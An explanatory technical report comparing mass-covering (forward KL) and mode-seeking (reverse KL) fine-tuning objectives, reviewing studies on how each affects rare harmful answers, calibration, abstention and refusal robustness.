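# Hedging and committing: how mass-covering and mode-seeking fine-tuning objectives fail on safety

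## Two ways of fitting a model to a target distribution

A mass-covering training objective penalises a model most for missing something the target distribution contains, while a mode-seeking objective penalises it most for producing something the target lacks. The distinction is standard in statistics, and researchers also use it to explain safety failures in language models. A common hypothesis is that mass-covering training preserves rare harmful answers, while mode-seeking training produces models that are confidently wrong and whose refusals break easily.

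### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model does not store one answer for each prompt. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

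$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_t q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the model as a probability distribution over all possible answers. The last step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero, so no answer is impossible. The low-probability answers form the tail. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, and a text of 500 tokens is then almost certain to contain at least one of them. Many systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Because of the tail, the harm an experimenter observes depends on the sampling settings as well as on the training.

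Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. It moves probability from some answers to others. The reference model is the model before fine-tuning, and the target distribution is the set of probabilities the model would give to answers if it met the training objective perfectly.

### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Write $p$ for the target and $q$ for the model, and leave out the prompt to save space. There are two ways round:

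$$\text{forward KL} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

$$\text{reverse KL} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping the arguments generally changes the value because it changes the factor in front of the logarithm. Forward KL averages over answers drawn from the target, while reverse KL averages over answers drawn from the model.

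The difference is greatest when the model gives no probability to an answer that the target contains. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, explains that the answer's term in forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. When that probability is zero, the answer's term in reverse KL is also zero, however much probability the target gives it. This is why forward KL is usually called mass-covering and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

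### Which training method minimises which divergence

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to make them more probable. Let $p$ be the distribution of the examples, and split the logarithm in forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log p(y) \;-\; \sum_y p(y) \log q(y)$$

The sum containing $\log p(y)$ does not involve the model, so training cannot change it. The remaining sum is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the examples, which is the SFT loss. Minimising the loss therefore minimises forward KL to the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on fine-tuning methods, gives the same derivation.

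The target is the collection of examples, not good behaviour in general. For most prompts the collection holds one answer or none, and under the formula any text outside the collection has target probability zero. An SFT model can write new text only because a neural network cannot raise the probability of one sentence without also raising that of similar ones. Much of what ends up in the tail comes from this spillover, which the formula does not describe.

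Reinforcement learning (RL) works from the model's own answers. The model writes some, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of correctness. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the standard objective has the same form in both cases:

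$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Now define a target that combines the two, with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, q_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $q_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the penalty cancels the reward terms, leaving the objective $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$. Since $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the model, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to $p^*$. This is easy to confuse with the reverse KL in the penalty, which compares the model with the reference model rather than with $p^*$. Practical RL algorithms only approximate this objective.

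Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, infer from the equivalence that choosing a target and approximating it are separate steps. Either can go wrong without the other. A harmful answer may remain after fine-tuning because the target contains it, or because the model never reached the target. The choice of divergence can be the cause only in the second case. They also point to generative distributional control, which uses forward KL but, like KL-penalised RL, has a target built by reweighting the original model. Forward KL therefore does not require a dataset of demonstrations, though in practice it is usually used with one.

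Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is harder to place. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Each training item is a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{q(y_l)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, each measured against its probability under the reference model.

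The literature disagrees on which divergence DPO corresponds to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, treats DPO as optimising the same objective as PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, which would make DPO a reverse-KL method. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that it corresponds to forward KL. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, class it as mode-seeking because lowering the probability of the rejected answer shifts probability disproportionately to answers that were already likely, but they grant that it does not minimise reverse KL. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and RLHF have different optima when a certain condition on the problem fails. A safety result from DPO is therefore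 weak evidence about either divergence.

### A harmful answer with probability 0.001

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one harmful and one safe. The target gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and the model gives it 0.000001. In a million draws, the target would produce about a thousand harmful answers and the model about one.

Forward KL weights each logarithm by the target's probability:

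$$0.001 \ln \frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \ln \frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0069 - 0.0010 = 0.0059 \text{ nats}$$

Reverse KL weights it by the model's:

$$0.000001 \ln \frac{0.000001}{0.001} + 0.999999 \ln \frac{0.999999}{0.999} \approx -0.000007 + 0.0010 \approx 0.0010 \text{ nats}$$

Forward KL is about six times as large as reverse KL. If the model's probability of the harmful answer falls by another factor of a thousand, forward KL rises to about 0.0128, while reverse KL stays at about 0.0010. If the probability is exactly zero, forward KL is infinite, but reverse KL is still about 0.0010, which is nearly a perfect fit.

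If the two probabilities are swapped, the target gives harm a probability of 0.000001 and the model still gives it 0.001, perhaps left over from its original training. The figures for the two objectives then swap as well.

| Harm in the target | Harm in the model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 0 | infinite | 0.0010 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |
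| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | infinite |

The familiar claim that forward KL preserves harmful behaviour is therefore true only of harm that the target contains. Forward KL penalises harm that the target lacks, but only weakly. Aboulalaâ describes the penalty for this surplus probability as zero, which is correct for the harmful answer's own term. The surplus still adds 0.0010 nats indirectly, because it lowers the probability of the safe answer.

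These totals do not show how hard training would push on the harmful answer. For that, Tajwar and colleagues derive what a single step of gradient descent does to a simple model in which the score of each answer can move independently. Under forward KL, the push on an answer is proportional to

$$p(y) - q(y)$$

and under reverse KL to

$$q(y)\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right]$$

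When the harmful answer has probability 0.001 in the target and 0.000001 in the model, the upward push on it is 0.000999 under forward KL and about 0.0000069 under reverse KL, a ratio of roughly 145. If the two probabilities are swapped, both pushes are downward, and the reverse-KL push is stronger by a factor of only about 7. The imbalance arises because the reverse-KL expression is multiplied by $q(y)$, so reverse KL has little effect on an answer that the model almost never gives, whether its probability should rise or fall.

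An SFT run on data with one harmful example in a thousand raises the probability of that example each time it trains on it. An RL run that starts from a model that gives harmful answers with probability 0.000001 would have to sample about a million answers to get a harmful one. If the model still gives harmful answers with probability 0.001, RL samples one about once in a thousand draws and can penalize it. SFT on clean data never trains on a harmful answer, so it lowers that answer's probability only by raising the probability of other answers.

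### Where the labels stop working

In the example, the same model minimizes both divergences, and it gives the harmful answer a probability of exactly 0.001. Reverse KL penalizes a model only slightly for leaving out the harm in a target, but it does not remove that harm. If a model can represent the target exactly and is trained to the minimum, it matches the target under either divergence, so the labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" do not describe the finished model.

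Real training may fall short of this because the model cannot represent the target or because training stops too early. Ji and colleagues stress the first cause, arguing that when the model cannot fit the target, reverse KL concentrates it on the main peaks, while forward KL spreads it over everything, including the low-probability regions between peaks. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) finds that the conditions for equivalence are rarely satisfied in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Tajwar and colleagues stress early stopping, because even a model that could fit the target takes a different path under each divergence, and to prevent overfitting, developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. It is hard to say how far a large model is from being able to fit its fine-tuning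 target, and the answer probably differs between a small distilled model and a large one that stays close to its starting point.

Reverse KL can also look mass-covering. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) minimised reverse KL to fit a single Gaussian to an equally weighted mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8. When the peaks were 4 units apart, the fit stretched across both, with much of its probability in the valley between them, instead of settling on one peak as the textbook account predicts. When they were 6 units apart, it settled on one peak, though it was the broader and lower of the two.

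This happens because reverse KL equals the cross-entropy between model and target minus the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is. Minimising reverse KL therefore rewards spread as well as agreement with the target, and when the peaks are close together, the gain from spreading outweighs the penalty for putting probability in the valley between them. When Omura and colleagues multiplied the entropy term by 0.6, the curve also settled on one peak at a distance of 4. Two bell curves are far simpler than a language model, but the example shows that minimising reverse KL isn't always mode-seeking and that the behaviour depends partly on the target's shape.

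### Confidence, abstention and refusal

The hypothesis also concerns confidence, which is usually judged by calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer or by asking the model to state a number.

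Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one figure. Sort $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group $b$ by its size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is their average, 0.1. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but it doesn't mean the model is useful. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and reports a confidence of 0.5 each time has an ECE close to zero.

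Maximum-likelihood training pushes a model towards calibration, as Aboulalaâ explains, but this calibration concerns which token comes next. A model calibrated in this sense can assign a high probability to a false sentence that people often write. Experiments have to measure calibration about truth separately.

Abstention means saying that one does not know the answer or that the question cannot be answered. Refusal means declining a request because it is judged harmful, and over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Some papers also use "refusal" for abstention. The two should be treated separately because abstaining depends on what the model knows, while refusing depends on what the request is for. A change in training could easily improve one and damage the other.

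### Two claims under test

The hypothesis combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The hedging claim is that models trained with mass-covering objectives still give some probability to rare harmful answers. The committing claim is that mode-seeking objectives produce confident errors and brittle refusals.

The best evidence for the hedging claim would be two models trained from the same starting point towards the same target, one with forward KL and one with reverse KL, where the forward-KL model gives harmful answers more often over many samples. Harm that rises with the share of harmful examples in the SFT data would be weaker evidence, because it shows only that the data matter. Evidence against the claim would be RL leaving a comparable tail of harmful answers, or SFT on clean data reducing harm as much as RL does. The worked example suggests that the source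 of the remaining harm also matters. Cleaning the fine-tuning data should remove most of the harm that came from that data, but it may not be enough to remove harm left over from earlier training, because forward KL penalises that harm only weakly.

If the committing claim is right, switching to reverse KL with the same reward and penalty strength should raise ECE, turn abstentions into false answers, or make refusals easier to break. The claim would be weaker if developers could remove the same failures by changing the reward, for example by giving credit for "I don't know", without changing the divergence. Equally confident errors after SFT would also count against it.

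Some researchers attribute false answers to mass-covering objectives instead. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) warn that forward KL can cause hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements. A small model trained to cover everything its larger teacher might write can end up giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. They argue that reverse KL can avoid such low-quality text but makes the output less varied. This need not contradict the claim that committing causes false answers, because the errors may be of different kinds. A false answer sampled from low-probability tokens should change or disappear when someone asks the same question again, whereas a model that has committed to a false answer should repeat it with high confidence. Experiments that record only the share of false answers cannot distinguish these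 two kinds of error.

The claim that mode-seeking objectives cause brittle refusals has the weakest connection to the mathematics. Both divergences compare answers only on the prompts used in training. A refusal is brittle when it fails on a prompt outside that set, such as a harmful request in unusual wording, so neither divergence measures brittleness. A mode-seeking objective might still lead to brittle refusals through its effect on how the network generalises, but that is a conjecture and does not follow from the definition of reverse KL.

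Most published comparisons set SFT against RL, which differ in much more than the direction of KL. SFT trains on other people's answers, while RL trains on the model's own and, unlike SFT, can directly lower the probability of bad answers. Lambert reports a case where these differences matter. In experiments, SFT forgets more of what a model already knew than RL does, although one would expect mass-covering training to preserve all the old abilities. One explanation he relays is still based on the divergences: a pretrained model's distribution has many peaks, and reverse KL can shift one without disturbing the rest. But he also describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who varied the source of the training answers separately from whether training directly lowered the probability of bad answers. The source accounted for the whole difference, and lowering the probability of bad answers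 had no discernible effect.

In RL, changing the strength of the penalty also changes the target distribution. As *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues, the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target. An RL model that gives the same answer every time may therefore have fitted its target well.

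## Experiments that changed only the divergence

Two studies come closest to training models from the same starting point towards the same target while changing only the divergence. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) defined the target with a formula and fitted models to it using four different divergences as the training objective, a method they named f-DPG. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) kept DPO's data and general form but replaced the reverse KL in its penalty with other divergences, and named the result f-DPO. Both studies used models that were small even for 2023.

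### Divergences between the two extremes

Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and define

$$D_f(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)$$

where $p$ is again the target and $q$ the model. Setting $f(t) = -\log t$ gives forward KL, and $f(t) = t \log t$ gives reverse KL.

Two other members matter here. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between $p(y)$ and $q(y)$. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

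$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The midpoint gives every answer at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, even if the model omits an answer in the target or adds one that isn't there. For a harmful answer with probability 0.001 in the target and 0.000001 in the model, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats, and it stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. For the same pair, forward KL is 0.0059 nats and reverse KL is 0.0010.

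The mixture can also be weighted towards one distribution. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the rescaled divergence becomes forward KL at one extreme of the weight and reverse KL at the other. The α-divergences also range between forward and reverse KL, but papers define α in opposite directions, so an α of 0.3 may be near forward KL in one paper and near reverse KL in another.

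### One target, four ways of fitting it

Go and colleagues proved that a single formula gives the gradient of every f-divergence:

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[ f'\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log q(y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. Ordinary RL uses the same expression with the reward in place of $-f'$, so minimising a divergence amounts to RL with a "pseudo-reward" of $-f'(q/p)$. The model writes an answer, and training compares the answer's probability under the target and under the model, then makes the answer more or less likely accordingly. All four versions train on the model's own answers, which removes one of the main differences between SFT and RL.

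| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Target's probability is 1,000 times the model's | Model's is 1,000 times the target's | Target excludes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $p/q$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(p/q) - 1$ | 5.9 | −7.9 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ if $p > q$, −½ if $p < q$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log(1 + p/q) - \log 2$ | 6.2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

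Only differences between pseudo-rewards matter, because training can subtract the average. Under forward KL the average is 1, so after subtraction an answer that the target excludes gets −1, while one that the model underrates a thousandfold gets 999. Under reverse KL, the reward for an answer the model underrates grows only logarithmically, but the penalty for one it overrates has no limit. Jensen–Shannon has reverse KL's logarithmic reward growth and forward KL's limited penalty.

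In one experiment, Go and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write texts of up to 40 tokens with positive sentiment. The reward was the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's score, and the penalty strength $\beta$ was 0.1, so the target was the reference model's probability multiplied by the tenth power of the score. Reverse KL produced the highest sentiment scores and the least varied text, with a Self-BLEU (a measure of overlap between samples) of 0.70 against 0.62 for forward KL. Its samples were also more fluent than forward KL's, as scored by a separate language model. Training with reverse KL reached by far the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Each of the other objectives reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

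Another task required each text to contain a particular word. The four words tested were all rare, ranging from "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in a thousand, to "Wikileaks", which it used in about eight per million. Rare harmful answers occur at similar frequencies, but here the target makes the rare output more common. One version of the target gave zero probability to any text without the word, which makes reverse KL infinite, so Go and colleagues could train with reverse KL only on a softer version that rewarded the word. Averaged over the four words, the required word appeared in 45% of texts after forward-KL training, 60% after reverse KL or total variation, and 66% after Jensen–Shannon. The standard deviations were 9 to 20 points, so only forward KL's low average stands out. Reverse KL again lowered entropy, but the generated sentences were no less varied.

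The bias tasks set targets for the whole distribution instead of single texts. In one, the goal was for half of the generated biographies to contain more female than male pronouns and for all of them to mention science. Reverse KL came closest to this goal but lost some diversity. In the other, a classifier scored how favourably the model wrote about Muslims, and the goal was to raise that score from 0.385 to 0.568, the score for Christians. Training raised the ratio between the two scores from 0.68 to 0.80 on average. Total variation did badly on this second task because the model began close to its target, and the pseudo-reward for total variation jumps between −½ and ½ however small the difference between model and target. The pseudo-reward was therefore mostly noise.

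For factual summaries, Go and colleagues switched to T5-small. A summary had to name at least four people, places or organisations, all of them found in the source article. The target again excluded every failing summary, so reverse KL could not be used. Jensen–Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL. The check covers only names, so a summary can pass and still say something false about the people it names.

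Across these experiments, reverse KL tended to produce high alignment scores and low diversity, forward KL tended to do the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon gave a good compromise each time. When Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task on larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, the divergences ranked in the same order. They expected the pattern to hold for still larger models, but a thirteenfold range of sizes within one model family is weak evidence for that.

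### Noise and recovery

Two of the results fit the textbook account poorly. In the required-word experiments, training with forward KL ended further from the target than training with the other divergences, even when the distance was measured in forward KL. Go and colleagues had tuned their training settings on the forward-KL version, so a lack of tuning does not explain this. They suspect noise. A model that writes "Wikileaks" in one text per 125,000 rarely samples such a text, and when it does, that text carries an enormous pseudo-reward. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse.

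This weakness probably does not carry over to SFT, which draws its examples from the data and so doesn't need to give rare ones enormous weight. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether SFT preserves rare harmful answers. It shows, however, that the source of the samples can matter as much as the direction of the KL.

The other surprise came from a test in which the model could certainly represent the target. Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back towards the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture. Under reverse KL, entropy fell sharply at first, as expected of a mode-seeking objective, but then recovered, and the model converged on the whole target. Under forward KL, the model made slow progress and even moved away from the target in total variation.

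Reverse KL reduced the model's diversity only temporarily. A developer who had stopped training during the dip would have concluded that mode-seeking training destroys diversity. In the sentiment task, where the model may have been unable to represent the target, diversity stayed low. Both results are consistent with the view that "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe how a model behaves when it fits the target imperfectly.

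### A different penalty inside DPO

Wang and colleagues showed that DPO can use other divergences with only one change to its loss, where $y_w$ is again the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta f'\!\left(\frac{q(y_w)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{q(y_l)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right) \right)$$

The derivative $f'(u)$, where $u = q/q_{\text{ref}}$, is $\log u + 1$ for reverse KL, which gives ordinary DPO. It is $-1/u$ for forward KL and $\log \frac{2u}{1+u}$ for Jensen–Shannon. The derivation does not cover total variation.

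In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies. They measured how often the model favoured the reply people had preferred, and how much its own replies varied when it wrote 25 for each prompt. Here α runs from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL).

| Penalty | Preference accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
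|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 |

The table seems to show the same trade-off as f-DPG, but forward KL's accuracy of 54.30% is close to the 50% that guessing would score. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs. If so, chance could produce 54.30%, and reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by a single pair. A model that had learned almost nothing from the preferences would also have kept most of its original diversity.

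Part of the gap may arise because the same $\beta$ gives a stronger penalty under some divergences than others. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that the preferred answer keeps its original probability while the rejected one falls. For the human choice to have a modeled probability of 73%, the rejected answer must fall to about 1/22,000 of its original probability under reverse KL and about 1/44,000 under Jensen–Shannon, but only to 1/11 under forward KL. Forward KL therefore requires a much smaller change to the model. The reverse-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties differ little when an answer loses probability, which may explain why the two behaved so similarly in the table.

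Wang and colleagues saw this difference in scale when they tried the same penalties in PPO on film reviews. The forward-KL penalty grew so much faster than the reverse-KL penalty that it made training unstable, and they had to move it out of the reward into a separate term. The comparison on HH would have been fairer with $\beta$ adjusted so that each model moved equally far from the reference model.

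Jensen–Shannon was slightly less accurate than reverse KL on HH but beat it on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, when GPT-4 judged the answers. Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, affected Self-BLEU more than the choice of divergence did. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 lowered the reverse-KL model's Self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.798, below the forward-KL model's 0.834 at temperature 1.0.

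### A bound on the change in calibration

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a model that stays close to a well-calibrated reference model must stay well calibrated. For two models $q_1$ and $q_2$ they derive

$$\mathrm{ECE}(q_1) - \mathrm{ECE}(q_2) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ 2\sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, q_2)} \right]$$

where the average runs over prompts $x$. The proof first shows that calibration error can grow by at most four times the total variation between the models. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits total variation to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, so the bound gives no reason to prefer forward or reverse KL. It depends only on how far the model moves.

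The bound is also loose. ECE cannot exceed 1, and the right-hand side reaches 1 when KL is only 0.125 nats.

A more serious problem is that the proof replaces ECE with the error on each prompt taken separately. The bound can fail for ordinary ECE, which averages over prompts with similar confidence. For example, the earlier model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has an ECE of zero. If fine-tuning moves 0.001 of probability to the wrong answer on every question, KL is 0.000002 nats, so the bound allows ECE to rise by 0.004. But every answer given with confidence 0.501 is now wrong, and every answer given with confidence 0.499 is right. If those two confidences fall into different groups, ECE jumps to about 0.5. This case is contrived, but it means the bound is at most a rough guide.

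The experiment is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with the same six penalties, at strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. To track ECE during training, they converted the model's scores for the two replies in each pair into probabilities and compared these with the human choices. ECE rose as training went on, but it rose less when the penalty was stronger. This suggests that weaker penalties and longer training raise ECE, whichever divergence is used. These results are about predicting which of two replies people preferred. They don't directly show whether the model's confidence in its statements matches how often they are true, which later calibration experiments address.

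Neither Go's nor Wang's group counted rare harmful answers over many samples, false answers to open questions, or refusals. Their results have nonetheless influenced safety advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reverse KL in DPO as "Good for safety (conservative)", on the grounds that the model avoids text the reference model would not write. But the reference model may occasionally write harmful text, and a penalty on text it would not write does not remove that harmful text.

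### Larger models since 2023

The closest successor to f-DPG is *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, by Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) at the same lab. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The target was the original model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed. They trained toward this target with α-divergences, which here run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1, and tested on 200 unseen problems.

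The trade-off reappeared, with settings very close to reverse KL giving the best chance of a correct proof on the first try, level with standard RL methods. A setting of 0.25, on the forward-KL side, solved the most problems when the model had 256 tries at each. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, also kept nearly all the hard problems solvable when it had a strong KL penalty, so strengthening the penalty can achieve some of the same effect as changing the divergence. Training was unstable near forward KL, as expected from the noise in f-DPG, and Kruszewski and colleagues had to cap the pseudo-reward as a result. They say they cannot yet tell whether the divergences lead to different final models or only to different paths during training.

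In proof generation, diversity leads to an occasional failed attempt, which the checker catches. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that looser adherence to the target could matter more when training a model to follow a policy. Their warning is a form of the hedging claim, but they did not test it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead changed the penalty in RL while training Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries. On the benchmark that matched the training data, the model solved 71.8% of tasks within 16 tries under reverse KL and 71.6% under forward KL. On mathematics problems, which the training had not covered, it averaged 48.5% under reverse KL and 61.0% under forward KL, compared with 60.4% before training. The difference on mathematics can't be attributed to the divergence alone, because the forward-KL penalty applied only to prompts that the original model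 already answered reliably, and the remaining prompts had no penalty.

Similar comparisons exist for preference training, mostly on small models. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the divergence as the training objective and compared six divergences on Pythia 2.8B. Their names for forward and reverse KL are the opposite of the ones used here. In this report's terms, a setting close to reverse KL did best. GPT-4 preferred its replies to the SFT model's 80.5% of the time, against 58.0% for DPO, which Han and colleagues class as forward KL. They trained only on the helpfulness part of HH, and tested only α-divergences on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tried several divergences on a half-billion-parameter model. The version it labels reverse KL ranked answers best, and Jensen–Shannon did little better than the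 version labelled KL, so an intermediate divergence is not always a good compromise. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) also build RL methods from f-divergences, but they address a different question because their divergences measure the gap between high-reward and low-reward answers.

One comparison does include a safety measure. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training that transfers a model's safe behaviour from widely used languages to languages with little training data. The model learned from its own samples, and the experimenters changed only the divergence in the distillation loss. They recorded how often harmful requests succeeded on MultiJail, a multilingual set of such requests, and on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

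| Divergence | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail (%) | Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | Llama-3-8B, MultiJail (%) | Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.79 | 9.53 | 2.67 | 3.84 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 10.85 | 8.02 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 10.04 | 7.62 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

Forward KL left the most harmful answers in all four columns and reverse KL the fewest, as the hedging claim predicts. This counts against the idea that mode-seeking training makes refusals easier to break. The differences are modest, between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points, and most of the harmful answers left under forward KL also remained under reverse KL, except for Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, where reverse KL cut them by more than half. Success rates on harmful requests also don't show whether a model has better judgement or is just more likely to refuse any request, since a model that refused everything would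 score zero.

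## What reinforcement learning aims at under each KL penalty

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how a model fits a fixed target, but in KL-penalised RL the penalty helps set the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the labels therefore do not carry over to this kind of training. Two models trained with different penalties may behave differently simply because they had different targets.

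### The target under a reverse penalty

The targets for both penalties follow from one condition. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same on every answer. With the usual reverse-KL penalty, this means that

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)} = c$$

for some constant $c$. Solving for $q(y)$ gives the target $p^*$ from the first section, in which an answer's probability is $q_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ divided by the constant $Z$.

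Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But $Z$ cancels when one answer is divided by another:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The ratio between two answers' probabilities in the target therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer is 2.7 times as likely in the target when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, it is about $10^{43}$ times as likely.

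Answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. When developers train a model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, a correct solution that was one-fifteenth as likely as another correct solution stays one-fifteenth as likely in the target, even if they weaken the penalty.

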